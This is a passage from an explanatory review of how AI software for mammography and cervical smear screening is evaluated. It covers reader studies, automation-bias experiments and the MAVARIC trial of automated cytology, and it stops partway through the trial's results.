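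In the British study, the program alone would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader. But at first screens, where readers have no earlier mammograms for comparison, the program would have recalled 7.1%, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, while detecting at least as many cancers.

### From the archive to the clinic

Investigators can also use archived decisions to simulate an arrangement that no clinic has used. In one such simulation, Kelly and colleagues replaced the second human reader with the program. They calculated that total reading time would fall by 32.1%, even with 60.3% more arbitration readings, and that cancer detection would rise by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on how a service arbitrates. The reader and program together found 231 cancers that the two readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two readers had found.

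The weak point of such a simulation is arbitration, because the archive can't show what arbitrators would have decided about women whom only the software flagged. The companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, included arbitration, covered 50,000 women from two British centres, and had a more modest result. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that the program performed about as well as a second reader who knew the first reader's opinion, and that some doctors distrusted its output.

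A threshold that suits archived images may also be wrong for new ones. In 2023 Kelly and colleagues ran the program at 12 London screening sites without affecting anyone's care. With a threshold set from older images, the program flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks they adjusted the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the readers' rates. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the archived images under a comparable definition of cancer, so the program ranked women as well as before.

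In the archived data, the program recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer Hologic machine, but 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. A laboratory or clinic that relies on a published threshold could therefore have far more recalls than it planned for, even if the software's AUC does not fall.

Google developed the program, and its employees took part in the study. A developer that tests its own product can choose the version, the threshold, the images to exclude and the readers to compare it with, and may leave a poor result unpublished. Kelly and colleagues limited this freedom by deciding in advance that the program would count as no worse than the readers if its accuracy was no more than five percentage points below theirs. The firewall in the DREAM challenge was a stronger safeguard because the teams could not inspect the test images.

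### Enriched test sets

Cancer is rare, so a reader would have to interpret thousands of ordinary screening mammograms before investigators could measure her sensitivity with any precision. Investigators therefore enrich the test set with cancers. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo* describes an independent test of three commercial programs on mammograms from 739 women with cancer and 8,066 healthy women. About 8% of these women had cancer, compared with a screen-detected rate of 0.5% in the programme they came from. The investigators resampled the women to restore the natural proportion, producing a set that represented 113,663 screenings. The vendors asked to remain anonymous, so clinics choosing a product could not tell which program was which.

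Reweighting like this works for software that scores each image independently of the others, but it can't correct for how readers behave in an enriched study. Readers soon notice that cancer is common, and they know that no patient depends on their answer, so they may recall more readily or search less carefully than at work. Experiments that vary the disease rate or deliberately show readers wrong prompts can measure some of these effects.

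Reader studies can differ greatly from screening practice, as their specificity figures suggest. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, cite a study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time. At 77% specificity, a screening programme would recall nearly a quarter of women without cancer, whereas the first readers in the British and Stockholm archives recalled fewer than 5% of them.

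These conditions may explain why AI looks better in reader studies than in comparisons with original screening decisions. *ESR Essentials* reports a systematic review in which AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 in reader studies of standard mammograms, compared with 0.81 for the readers. But when investigators compared AI with the original readings of mammograms from consecutive screened women, the two were about equally accurate.

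In a well-known 2019 comparison by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, software outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. The radiologists' readings came from earlier studies, at least some of which used enriched sets to compare standard mammograms with tomosynthesis, according to *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*. The radiologists were therefore working under study conditions.

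Readers assisted by software can also do worse than the software alone. *Artificial intelligence in breast imaging* cites a mammography study in which assistance raised the radiologists' AUC from 0.810 to 0.881, while the software alone had an AUC of 0.940. The radiologists did not make full use of the software's output in that test set, though the software might perform worse on a clinic's mammograms.

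### Smears read with and without help

Deep-learning software has produced larger gains for readers of smears, especially inexperienced ones. *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (Xue, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program developed on whole slides from 17,397 women and tested on 10,826 more. In the reader study, the program's sensitivity was 9% higher than the cytopathologists', and using it cut reading time from 218 to 30 seconds per slide.

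They also tested the program alone in community screening, where its sensitivity was 0.878, compared with 0.854 for senior cytopathologists. The difference is statistically negligible and could reflect a single woman, since 36 and 35 out of 41 would give the same two figures. The evidence that the program had lower specificity is stronger (0.831 compared with 0.901). For every 10,000 women without disease, the program would wrongly flag about 700 more than the senior readers.

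When junior cytopathologists used the program on slides from women who attended hospitals for screening, their sensitivity rose from 0.657 to 0.857 and their specificity from 0.737 to 0.840. They also did better with the program when triaging women who had tested positive for HPV. These juniors may have gained far more than experienced readers would, because they had more room to improve.

How the software assists the reader also matters. *Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) compared four ways of reading in a randomised crossover study with 108 cytopathologists and 1,620 archived slides. In concurrent reading, the reader sees the software's findings from the start. When the software acts as second reader, the cytopathologist first examines the slide without it and then checks its findings. In triage, the software sorts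 the slides before the cytopathologist reads them.

| Way of reading | Gain in sensitivity | Gain in specificity | Median time per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | (66.2% at baseline) | (72.5% at baseline) | 200 seconds |
| Software as second reader | 20.2% | 13.2% | 235 seconds |
| Concurrent | 17.3% | 10.8% | 53 seconds |
| Triage | 16.7% | 22.3% | 130 seconds |

The second-reader arrangement gave the largest gain in sensitivity, but it was slower than unaided reading because it added a step to a full reading. Concurrent reading took 53 seconds per slide, compared with 200 for unaided reading. At that speed, readers probably do not search most of the slide themselves, and so depend more on what the software selects. The cytopathologists still preferred concurrent reading, although they gave triage the highest overall score.

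Triage raised specificity most, as expected if the software cleared many normal slides before readers could misjudge them. Filtering out slides can't by itself raise sensitivity, so the 16.7% gain in sensitivity implies that readers judged the remaining slides differently. They may have seen what the software had found, or looked harder because they knew it had flagged the slide.

In another crossover trial, Xue tested whether the software helped four cytopathologists with only one to three years of experience. They read slides from 1,920 women at four Chinese centres, once with the software and once at the microscope, four weeks apart. Sensitivity was 85.7% with the software and 71.3% without it, a difference of 14.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 21.1). Specificity was similar, at 86.5% and 85.1%, and reading time fell from 175 seconds to 31 with the software.

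The trial randomised the order of reading, so it controls for practice and for differences between slides. It does not isolate the effect of the software's findings, because the readers also switched from a microscope to digital images. It also does not show how much the software would help senior readers.

The software alone had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 84.0%, according to ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026). The readers therefore rejected some of its correct findings, and gained only 2.5 points of specificity over the software alone. The software missed some lower-grade abnormalities but no high-grade lesions or cancers. ReachMD adds that the readers knew they were being studied and that senior cytopathologists decided the correct answer for each slide without confirmation on tissue. A result that agreed with theirs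 counted as correct even if a biopsy would have shown otherwise.

### Practice and speed

Readers may also need time to get used to a new system. In *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening* (Zhao, 2024), two pathologists read galleries from 32,451 smears that the AICyte system had scanned. They averaged 55 seconds per case for the first 3,000 cases, 13 seconds for the last 6,000, and 22 seconds overall. Zhao compared the overall average with a manual reading time of 180 seconds, which is an approximation.

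A later AICyte study, *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, used galleries of 20 images. At 13 seconds a case, a reader would spend about two-thirds of a second on each image. Readers may work this fast because they have learned the display or because they have become less careful. Reading times alone are not enough to tell which, and one would have to compare the readers' accuracy in the early and late cases.

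The later study, which covered 485 selected slides and focused on abnormal glandular cells, also had a design that favoured the galleries. One pathologist read the slides under the microscope, and a month later he and two colleagues read the galleries. The final gallery diagnosis was the one that at least two of the three agreed on. Any advantage of the galleries over the microscope could therefore come from having three opinions instead of one.

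### Verification bias in smear studies

Studies that use tissue as the standard have a different problem, because doctors rarely take a biopsy from a woman with a normal smear. Suppose 10,000 women have smears and 100 have CIN2+. A reader flags 70 of the 100, and 900 of the 9,900 women without CIN2+, so her sensitivity is 70% and her specificity is 91%. If every flagged woman has a biopsy but only a tenth of the others do, the biopsies confirm the 70 cases she flagged but reveal only 3 of the 30 she missed, and her sensitivity appears to be 96%. Among the women without CIN2+, 900 flagged and 900 unflagged have biopsies, so her specificity appears to be 50%.

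In Zhao's results for CIN2+, sensitivity was 97.89% with and without AICyte, while specificity was 6.77% for the original readings and 16.19% with AICyte. A specificity of 6.77% means that the original readers flagged 93% of the women without CIN2+, which no laboratory does in ordinary screening. The rate was probably this high because most of the women with tissue results had a biopsy due to an abnormal smear. Comparing the two readings may still be informative, since both used the same women, but neither sensitivity is a reliable estimate for a screening programme.

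The same caution applies to AICyte's version of "no further review". When Zhao let the software clear the half of the slides it ranked as least suspicious, its sensitivity for CIN2+ was 99.30%, and it cleared no slide with a high-grade lesion or cancer. But few women with normal smears have a biopsy, so disease that both the original reader and the software missed would mostly not have been counted.

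Bao and Wang (2020) avoided the bias by studying 2,145 women whom doctors had referred for further examination. They made two slides from each woman's sample and randomly assigned one to reading with AI and the other to skilled cytologists. *How Can a High-Performance Screening Strategy Be Determined for Cervical Cancer Prevention?* reports that every woman was due to have a colposcopy and biopsies from all four quadrants of the cervix, whatever her smear showed. Reading with AI was about as sensitive as expert reading (ratio 1.01) and more specific (ratio 1.26), according to *Diagnosis of Cervical Cancer and Pre-Cancerous Lesions by Artificial Intelligence*.

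The investigators needed a biopsy from every woman, so they had to choose women with symptoms, a suspicious examination or an earlier abnormal result. Disease is more common in this group than in routine screening, and may be more advanced and easier to see. The healthy women also differ, since many have inflammation or minor changes that can look like precancer. Accuracy may therefore be higher or lower in routine screening.

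## Experiments on how readers respond to right and wrong prompts

Software may make readers more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong, and a comparison of average accuracy with and without it can hide these opposite effects. Experimenters separate them by selecting cases on which the software failed or by making up wrong advice. Most are testing for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, including the absence of a prompt, despite available evidence to the contrary.

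### Cancers without a correct prompt

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 mammograms on which ImageChecker had done badly. Of the 30 that showed cancer, the software had marked 10 correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong place, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty British readers interpreted the set with the marks. All had used ImageChecker in an earlier trial of 50 readers, where it marked about 75% of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would do worse this time.

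Readers who saw the computer's marks recalled only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cancers were just hard to see, Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to interpret the same mammograms without the marks. These readers recalled 68%.

| Correct decisions | With CAD (20 readers) | Without CAD (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
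| Cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Normal mammograms with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal mammograms with no mark | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers then reviewed the mammograms again, knowing the cancers' locations. From their comments, the investigators judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Excluding these cancers raised both figures, to 61% with CAD and 73% without, but a gap remained.

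The investigators could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in ways other than whether they saw the marks. Readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. That 9-point gap was not statistically significant, but if it reflects a general reluctance to recall, the missing marks could account for about 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers.

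Some readers did not notice how often the software failed. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

The absence of a mark can also reassure a reader correctly. Alberdi and colleagues re-examined the trial and found that readers who had been unsure about a normal mammogram tended to move towards "no recall" when they saw it with CAD. Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, describes another study of older CAD in which detection of unmarked cancers fell less. Readers found 37.4% of unmarked masses without CAD and 30.1% with it, while detection of marked masses hardly changed, from 82.7% to 83.1%.

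The trial had found no average effect of CAD. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for groups of readers whom CAD had helped or hindered. They measured each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity without CAD, minus 1, which gives 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for a perfect reader. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

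With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The software correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, and the six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of these 15 when they used it (3.4 to 25.7). Their sensitivity for the difficult cancers fell from 40% to about 26%, slightly below the other readers' 29% without CAD.

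The result for the skilled readers is based on about 90 decisions, and the investigators drew the boundaries between groups after seeing where the effects appeared. They also identified the six most skilled readers by their unaided scores, so some of the six may just have read unusually well in the unaided session and returned to their usual level in the other. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this, because their measure of skill was only weakly related to sensitivity. The finding still needs to be tested with groups chosen in advance.

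### Wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists a suggested BI-RADS category for the whole mammogram instead of marks. The BI-RADS scale runs from normal through benign to highly suspicious. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The readers believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up.

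| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced readers | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced readers | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, without an unaided reading of the same mammograms, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to help from the right suggestions and how much to harm from the wrong ones. Experience clearly reduced the effect, whereas Povyakalo and colleagues had found the greatest harm among the most skilled readers. The two findings may not conflict, because skill is different from years of experience, and a missing mark is different from an explicit wrong answer.

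In a study by Pesapane and colleagues (2026), reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them once alone, once with AI suggestions, and once with suggestions plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the software. The experimenters secretly moved 30% of the suggestions by one category. When the wrong suggestion came before the radiologist's own decision, the radiologist followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). The share was 41.7% for the two least experienced radiologists and 30.0% for the two most experienced.

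A wrong category can be too high or too low, so such experiments combine two errors, following a false alarm and accepting false reassurance. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates them better. In this experiment, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the software falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the marks. Very experienced readers called these scans unremarkable equally often with and without the marks.

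Mammography readers do not always follow false prompts. In a Nottingham experiment, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (*Automation bias in action*, 2026) had ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women for whom it gave false prompts. With the AI, median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, but specificity on the falsely prompted women rose from 21% to 39%.

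The software's scores out of 100 may explain the second result, which may seem odd because more prompts ought to mean more recalls. These mammograms had looked suspicious to the readers before they saw any prompt, and a low score beside a prompt may have reassured them in the same way as no prompt. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one woman with three false prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read without prompts, and two did when they saw the prompts.

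However, all ten readers worked without AI first. If they became less inclined to recall in the second round for some other reason, that would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Randomising the order would have ruled this out.

### Search and judgement

Taib and colleagues recorded eye movements to see whether readers missed unprompted cancers because they searched less. On cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On false prompts, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that eye movements changed only where the software was wrong.

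Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less thoroughly, but fixations became only about 6% less frequent, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Reduced search may therefore explain only part of the fall in sensitivity. Readers probably looked at some of the cancers and decided not to recall the patient.

Experiments with volunteers give more direct evidence of an effect on judgement. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants looked for masses on mammograms and said whether each was cancerous. When the software's cue was wrong, they were more likely to find the cancer but call it benign. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes kept the same BI-RADS category but became more or less confident after seeing the AI's result. Their most common stated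 reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

A narrower search can help when the software is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025) reports that with AI, the radiologists looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Their AUC rose by 4%, with no significant change in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which holds as long as the software has marked the cancer. If it hasn't, the cancer may be in the part of the breast that the reader skips.

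### Dismissing true prompts

Readers can also fail to act on a correct prompt because they have learned that most prompts are false. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, older CAD placed at least one prompt on 64% of mammograms.

*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* tested how practising radiologists allow for false prompts. The radiologists estimated the probability of cancer from a CAD result, and the experimenters varied the system's false-alarm rate. The radiologists took that rate into account when the system called a mammogram positive, but ignored it when the result was negative.

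An invented example suggests that this is fairly sensible. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have cancer and the software flags 45 of them. If it also flags 5% of the healthy women, about 1 in 12 flagged women has cancer. If it flags 50% of the healthy women, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged women have cancer. The risk among unflagged women is very low either way, about 1 in 1,900 in the first case and 1 in 1,000 in the second. Prompts from better software should therefore be much more persuasive. But readers used to dismissing prompts from older CAD may also dismiss newer prompts that deserve attention.

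The habit is hard to prove from readers' decisions alone. In the 2004 experiment, readers with CAD failed to recall correctly marked cancers in 19% of decisions, compared with 10% for readers without it. Readers with CAD may have learned from false marks elsewhere to disregard the true ones, but the difference could also be due to chance. In the study of prompt size, readers were more likely to recall a cancer that appeared as a mass if its prompt was large. They may have been responding to the prompt, or to a larger and more obvious mass beneath it.

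### When disease is rare

With or without software, readers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a typical laboratory experiment on visual search, the target is present in half the images, whereas screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes. A reader who rarely finds anything may stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before calling something suspicious.

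Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

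The radiologists also believed they were reading for real patients in the clinic, whereas they knew the session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful in the clinic and so reduced misses there. False alarms were slightly less common in the clinic, as the prevalence effect predicts, but the difference was not significant. In an earlier experiment (2011), Evans and other colleagues found that cytologists also missed more abnormalities in images of cervical cells when few of the images were abnormal.

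Triage changes how often the remaining images show disease:

Prevalence after triage = original prevalence × share of cancers kept ÷ share of examinations kept

In an editorial on the study by Gommers and colleagues, Wolfe points out that if software removed half the mammograms in a population with 0.4% prevalence, prevalence in the rest would be only 0.8%. That is still below the 1% at which the clinic's radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Even if software sent radiologists 30% of the mammograms, containing 95% of the cancers, prevalence would reach only about 1.3%. For smears, removing the lowest-ranked 25% of slides can raise prevalence by at most a third.

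When triage sends low-scoring mammograms to a single reader instead of clearing them, cancer is much rarer in the group she reads. In the last example, the low-scoring 70% of mammograms contain 5% of the cancers, or about one per 3,500 women. The reader may find a cancer only once in several months, and if she knows the score, she also knows that the software rated cancer unlikely. Both the prevalence effect and trust in the software's negative result would make her more likely to miss a cancer. The prevalence effect should be weaker in laboratories that read smears only from women with HPV.

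### What reduces the harm

The oldest remedy is to show the software's output only after a full first reading. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this with volunteers looking for rare cancers. Some participants saw the cues from the start, while others searched first, then saw the cues and confirmed or changed their answer. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and gave no more false alarms. This went against critics' prediction that people would search carelessly if they knew help was coming. When the cue was correct, however, those who searched first missed slightly more cancers (11%) than those who saw the cues from the start (6%). Letting participants choose whether to consult the software worked badly, because they did so on only 34% of trials.

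People who read the images before seeing any advice can still give up a correct judgement. When Pesapane and colleagues showed radiologists the wrong category after a first reading, they switched to it from a correct answer in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), almost as often as they followed wrong advice that came first. Readers in the 2004 experiment were also told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. A first reading probably does more to keep prompts from affecting how readers search the images than to keep them from affecting what readers decide.

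Heatmaps roughly halved the errors that Pesapane and colleagues measured. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 17.8% of readings when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second. But the heatmaps always appeared in the third round, after the radiologists had seen the same mammograms twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. RSNA reports that Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, which his experiment did not test. Showing probabilities with prompts would not help with a cancer that has no prompt, unless the software also scored the whole examination.

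Warning people about the software's drawbacks can reduce over-reliance on it if the warning is strong enough. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that telling participants about these drawbacks made no difference in a first experiment. A stronger message, with instructions, reduced over-reliance in a second experiment and again in a third, where cancers were rarer. All three experiments measured the effect soon after the warning, so they don't show whether it would last through months of screening in which the software is nearly always right.

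Pesapane also recommends training readers on common AI failures and on cases where readers and AI disagreed. The 2004 readers' experience suggests that the content of such training matters. Before the original trial, instructors had told them how often to expect prompts and shown them cases that tend to produce inappropriate ones. This prepared them for false prompts, but their largest losses were on cancers with no prompt.

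Developers could also reduce the number of cancers that the software fails to prompt. Taib and colleagues ask vendors to do this without adding prompts, because readers in their study took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more prompts and 25 seconds over those with none. Lowering the threshold for a prompt would mark more cancers but also add prompts, so the software would have to improve.

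### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects readers while they use the software, but readers might also lose skill over time, which would show when they work without it. The best-known evidence of this loss comes from colonoscopy, not from mammography or cervical cytology. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres before and after they began using AI to find polyps. In examinations performed without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas (polyps that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could have contributed. Searching a moving video in real time is also a different task from reading a still image.

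Trainees could be affected differently, because they may never learn to search images unaided. In her editorial on the Nottingham study, Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, asks for particular care in preparing young radiologists.

### From the laboratory to screening

Readers get wrong advice more often in these experiments than in practice. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main part of the Dratsch experiment and in the Pesapane experiment, and the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the Nottingham set. The percentages describe what readers do when the software is wrong, so a screening programme has to multiply them by how often its own software is wrong to estimate how often readers will respond this way. The experiments also share the artificial conditions of other reader studies.

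A reader might interpret 5,000 mammograms a year, 30 of them with cancer, using software that misses 10% of cancers. She would then see three cancers a year that the software missed. If her sensitivity for those cancers drops from 71% to 39%, as in Nottingham, she misses about one a year that she would have found without the software. That loss has to be weighed against what she gains from correct prompts on the other 27, and a second reader may still find the cancer she missed.

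The effect per case could be larger in screening than in an experiment. The Nottingham readers had little experience with the software, whereas a reader who has used it for years will have seen it give the right answer thousands of times. Its misses come to light only months or years later, so she has little chance to learn from them. Observations from practice are consistent with this. American radiologists who read both with and without older CAD had lower sensitivity with it, and readers in Germany spent less time on mammograms that the software classified as normal.

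For cervical smears, the closest equivalents to the computer giving no prompt are a set of fields that all look normal and a gallery with nothing suspicious in its first rows. The experiments with wrong advice described here used mammograms and brain scans, so they do not measure how much less carefully a cytologist looks in either case.

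## Trials of automated reading in cervical screening

A screening trial can show how much precancer a laboratory finds when women are sent to a clinic on the basis of its results. The most informative trial of automated smear reading is MAVARIC (Manual Assessment Versus Automated Reading In Cytology), which took place in Greater Manchester. According to Kitchener and colleagues, no earlier randomised trial was large enough and suitably designed to show whether automated reading detects as much CIN2+ as manual reading. A review for the NHS research programme had called for independent studies in 2005. Most of the papers it covered dealt with PAPNET and AutoPap 300 QC, which were already obsolete.

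### The design of MAVARIC

Between March 2006 and February 2009, the Manchester Cytology Centre enrolled 73,266 women's samples and kept 72,837 in the trial. The trial randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and 48,271 to paired reading, in which each slide had both an automated and a manual reading. It tested two systems, the ThinPrep Imaging System with 22 fields of view and the FocalPoint Guided Screener with 10. Each system works with a different liquid preparation, so the investigators allocated whole general practices to one preparation or the other. Existing contracts kept some practices from following the allocation. The manufacturers trained the staff and supplied prices but took no part in running the trial or analysing its results.

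In the paired group, the automated reading came first. If the reader found nothing in the selected fields, a colleague made the usual rapid review of the whole slide. Neither of them left ink marks, and the trial coordinator removed their results before returning the slide to the ordinary pile, so the manual reader could not tell that anyone had already read it. The ThinPrep system needs a darker stain than usual, and the laboratory used that stain on all its ThinPrep slides so that the color would not reveal an earlier reading.

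The manual-only group helped to hide which slides had two readings and served as a check that manual reading in the paired group was typical. Among routine samples, manual readers reported an abnormality on 5.5% of adequate slides in both groups.

Whichever reading was worse decided whether the woman went to colposcopy, with an HPV test settling the low-grade results. Most women with two negative readings did not have a colposcopy, so the trial cannot give the sensitivity of either reading. It can give the ratio of the two, because the unknown number of women with CIN2+ is the same for both readings and cancels out:

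Relative sensitivity = CIN2+ cases flagged by automated reading ÷ CIN2+ cases flagged by manual reading

### How much disease each reading found

| Women with CIN2+ | Automated reading positive | Automated reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading positive | 577 | 83 |
| Manual reading negative | 31 | 16 |

Manual reading flagged 660 women with CIN2+ and automated reading flagged 608, which gives a relative sensitivity of 0.92. The 16 women whom neither reading flagged had a colposcopy for other reasons. *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*, by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.95. The executive summary gives the lower limit as 0.85, but the counts in the table produce 0.89.

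The investigators had decided in advance to accept automated reading if its sensitivity was less than five percentage points below that of manual reading. They assumed from earlier research that manual reading finds 79% of cases, so the 8% relative loss equals 6.3 percentage points. The confidence interval, converted the same way, runs from about 4 to 9 points. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that automated reading found less disease, but weaker evidence that the loss exceeded the five-point limit.

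The relative sensitivity for CIN3 or worse was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99). For CIN2 or worse in routine samples from women aged 25 to 64, it was 0.90 with FocalPoint and 0.92 with ThinPrep, but the trial had too few cases to show whether the two systems differed.

Automated reading was slightly more specific than manual reading, at 97.3% compared with 96.8% (relative specificity 1.006). Kitchener and colleagues calculate that manual reading would lead to 250 more colposcopies in the paired group and find 47 more cases of CIN2+, or about one case for every five extra colposcopies. They consider the extra colposcopies worthwhile because the yield is at least as good as that of colposcopy after a low-grade smear and a positive HPV test.

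Comparing the two randomised groups would not have revealed the loss. Doctors found CIN2+ in 1.6% of women in the manual-only group and 1.5% in the paired group, even though every woman in the paired group had her slide read twice. The manual-only group happened to include more samples from colposcopy clinics, where disease is more common. Comparing two readings of the same slide avoids such differences between groups.

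The 8% loss is for the laboratory's whole procedure, which included safeguards that did not depend on the software. The scanners failed to process 1,721 slides (3.6%), and for these the investigators used the manual result for both methods, since a working laboratory would read them by hand. Rapid review also caught some cases that the first reader had missed. Among slides with a final high-grade result, the first reader had called 3.6% negative with automated reading and 2.4% with manual reading. A laboratory that skipped rapid review might therefore lose more than 8%.

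Many of the CIN2+ cases that automated reading missed were on slides with minor changes. After all checks, automated reading graded 4.2% of slides as borderline or mild, and manual reading graded 5.5% that way. Of the 83 women with CIN2+ whom only manual reading flagged, 54 had a borderline or mild smear. Manual reading graded the other 29 smears as moderate or worse, including 17 as severe or worse, so the missed cases were not all doubtful.

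### Location errors and interpretation errors

After the trial, two pathologists and the trial coordinator reviewed the software-selected fields from slides on which only manual reading had led to a diagnosis of CIN2+. They did not see the earlier results and decided by majority whether abnormal cells were present. This separated interpretation errors from location errors.

The panel reviewed 61 of the 83 slides and found 46 interpretation errors and 15 location errors. Both systems showed the same pattern. Most of the other 22 slides were inaccessible because someone had already signed them out on the FocalPoint machine. Even if all 22 had location errors, interpretation errors would account for 46 of the 83 misses (55%).

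Six of the 15 location errors occurred on slides that FocalPoint had classified as "no further review", so no reader had looked at selected fields on them. Readers did look at the fields on the remaining 55 slides, and the software had left out the abnormal cells on only nine of these. Halford and colleagues, whose review Kitchener and colleagues cite, similarly found that the fields selected by the ThinPrep system included abnormal cells on 31 of 37 missed slides, though usually in only about five of the 22 fields.

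The panel may have been more likely than an ordinary reader to see abnormalities. Every slide it reviewed came from a woman with CIN2+, including ten that the investigators added as controls because both readings had been positive. Reviewers who knew this could have called a doubtful cell abnormal when a reader working through a run of normal slides would reasonably have passed it. If so, the review overstates the number of interpretation errors.

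The panel also looked for reasons for 39 of the interpretation errors. On nine slides the fields held too few cells, and on six they held dense, dark clusters that are hard to interpret. On seven, the abnormal cells were at the edge of a field. A manual reader moves the slide so that successive fields overlap, which brings a cell at the edge of one field towards the middle of the next. A reader who moves between 10 or 22 separate fields loses this overlap and the surrounding cells that help her judge an ambiguous group. The panel found no reason for another nine errors, all on ThinPrep slides.

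The software can partly cause an interpretation error, because a cell at the edge of a field counts as presented even though the reader had a worse view of it than she would have had on the whole slide.

### Slides that the software cleared

MAVARIC also tested FocalPoint's "no further review" category, in which the software placed 4,569 of 20,882 slides (22%). The rankings of another 2,522 slides were lost. Manual readers still examined every slide in the category, so the investigators could see what a laboratory would have missed by archiving them unread. Ten of the 321 women with CIN2+ (3.1%) had a slide in this category. Their diagnoses included one early invasive cancer, one glandular lesion and two cases of CIN3. Rapid review would not have caught any of these four.

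The category contained two of the 222 cases of CIN2+ in routine samples, and Kitchener and colleagues conclude that the software would miss less than 1% of CIN2+ if laboratories used it only for routine screening. Because this estimate is based on two cases, the true figure could be as high as about 3%. The other eight cases in the category were among 99 in women whose samples were not routine, many of whom had had an earlier abnormality. The software would have missed about 8% of the CIN2+ in that group, which supports the FDA's advice to restrict the category to routine samples.

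The trial's results for FocalPoint's five risk groups show what would happen if a laboratory cleared more slides unread.

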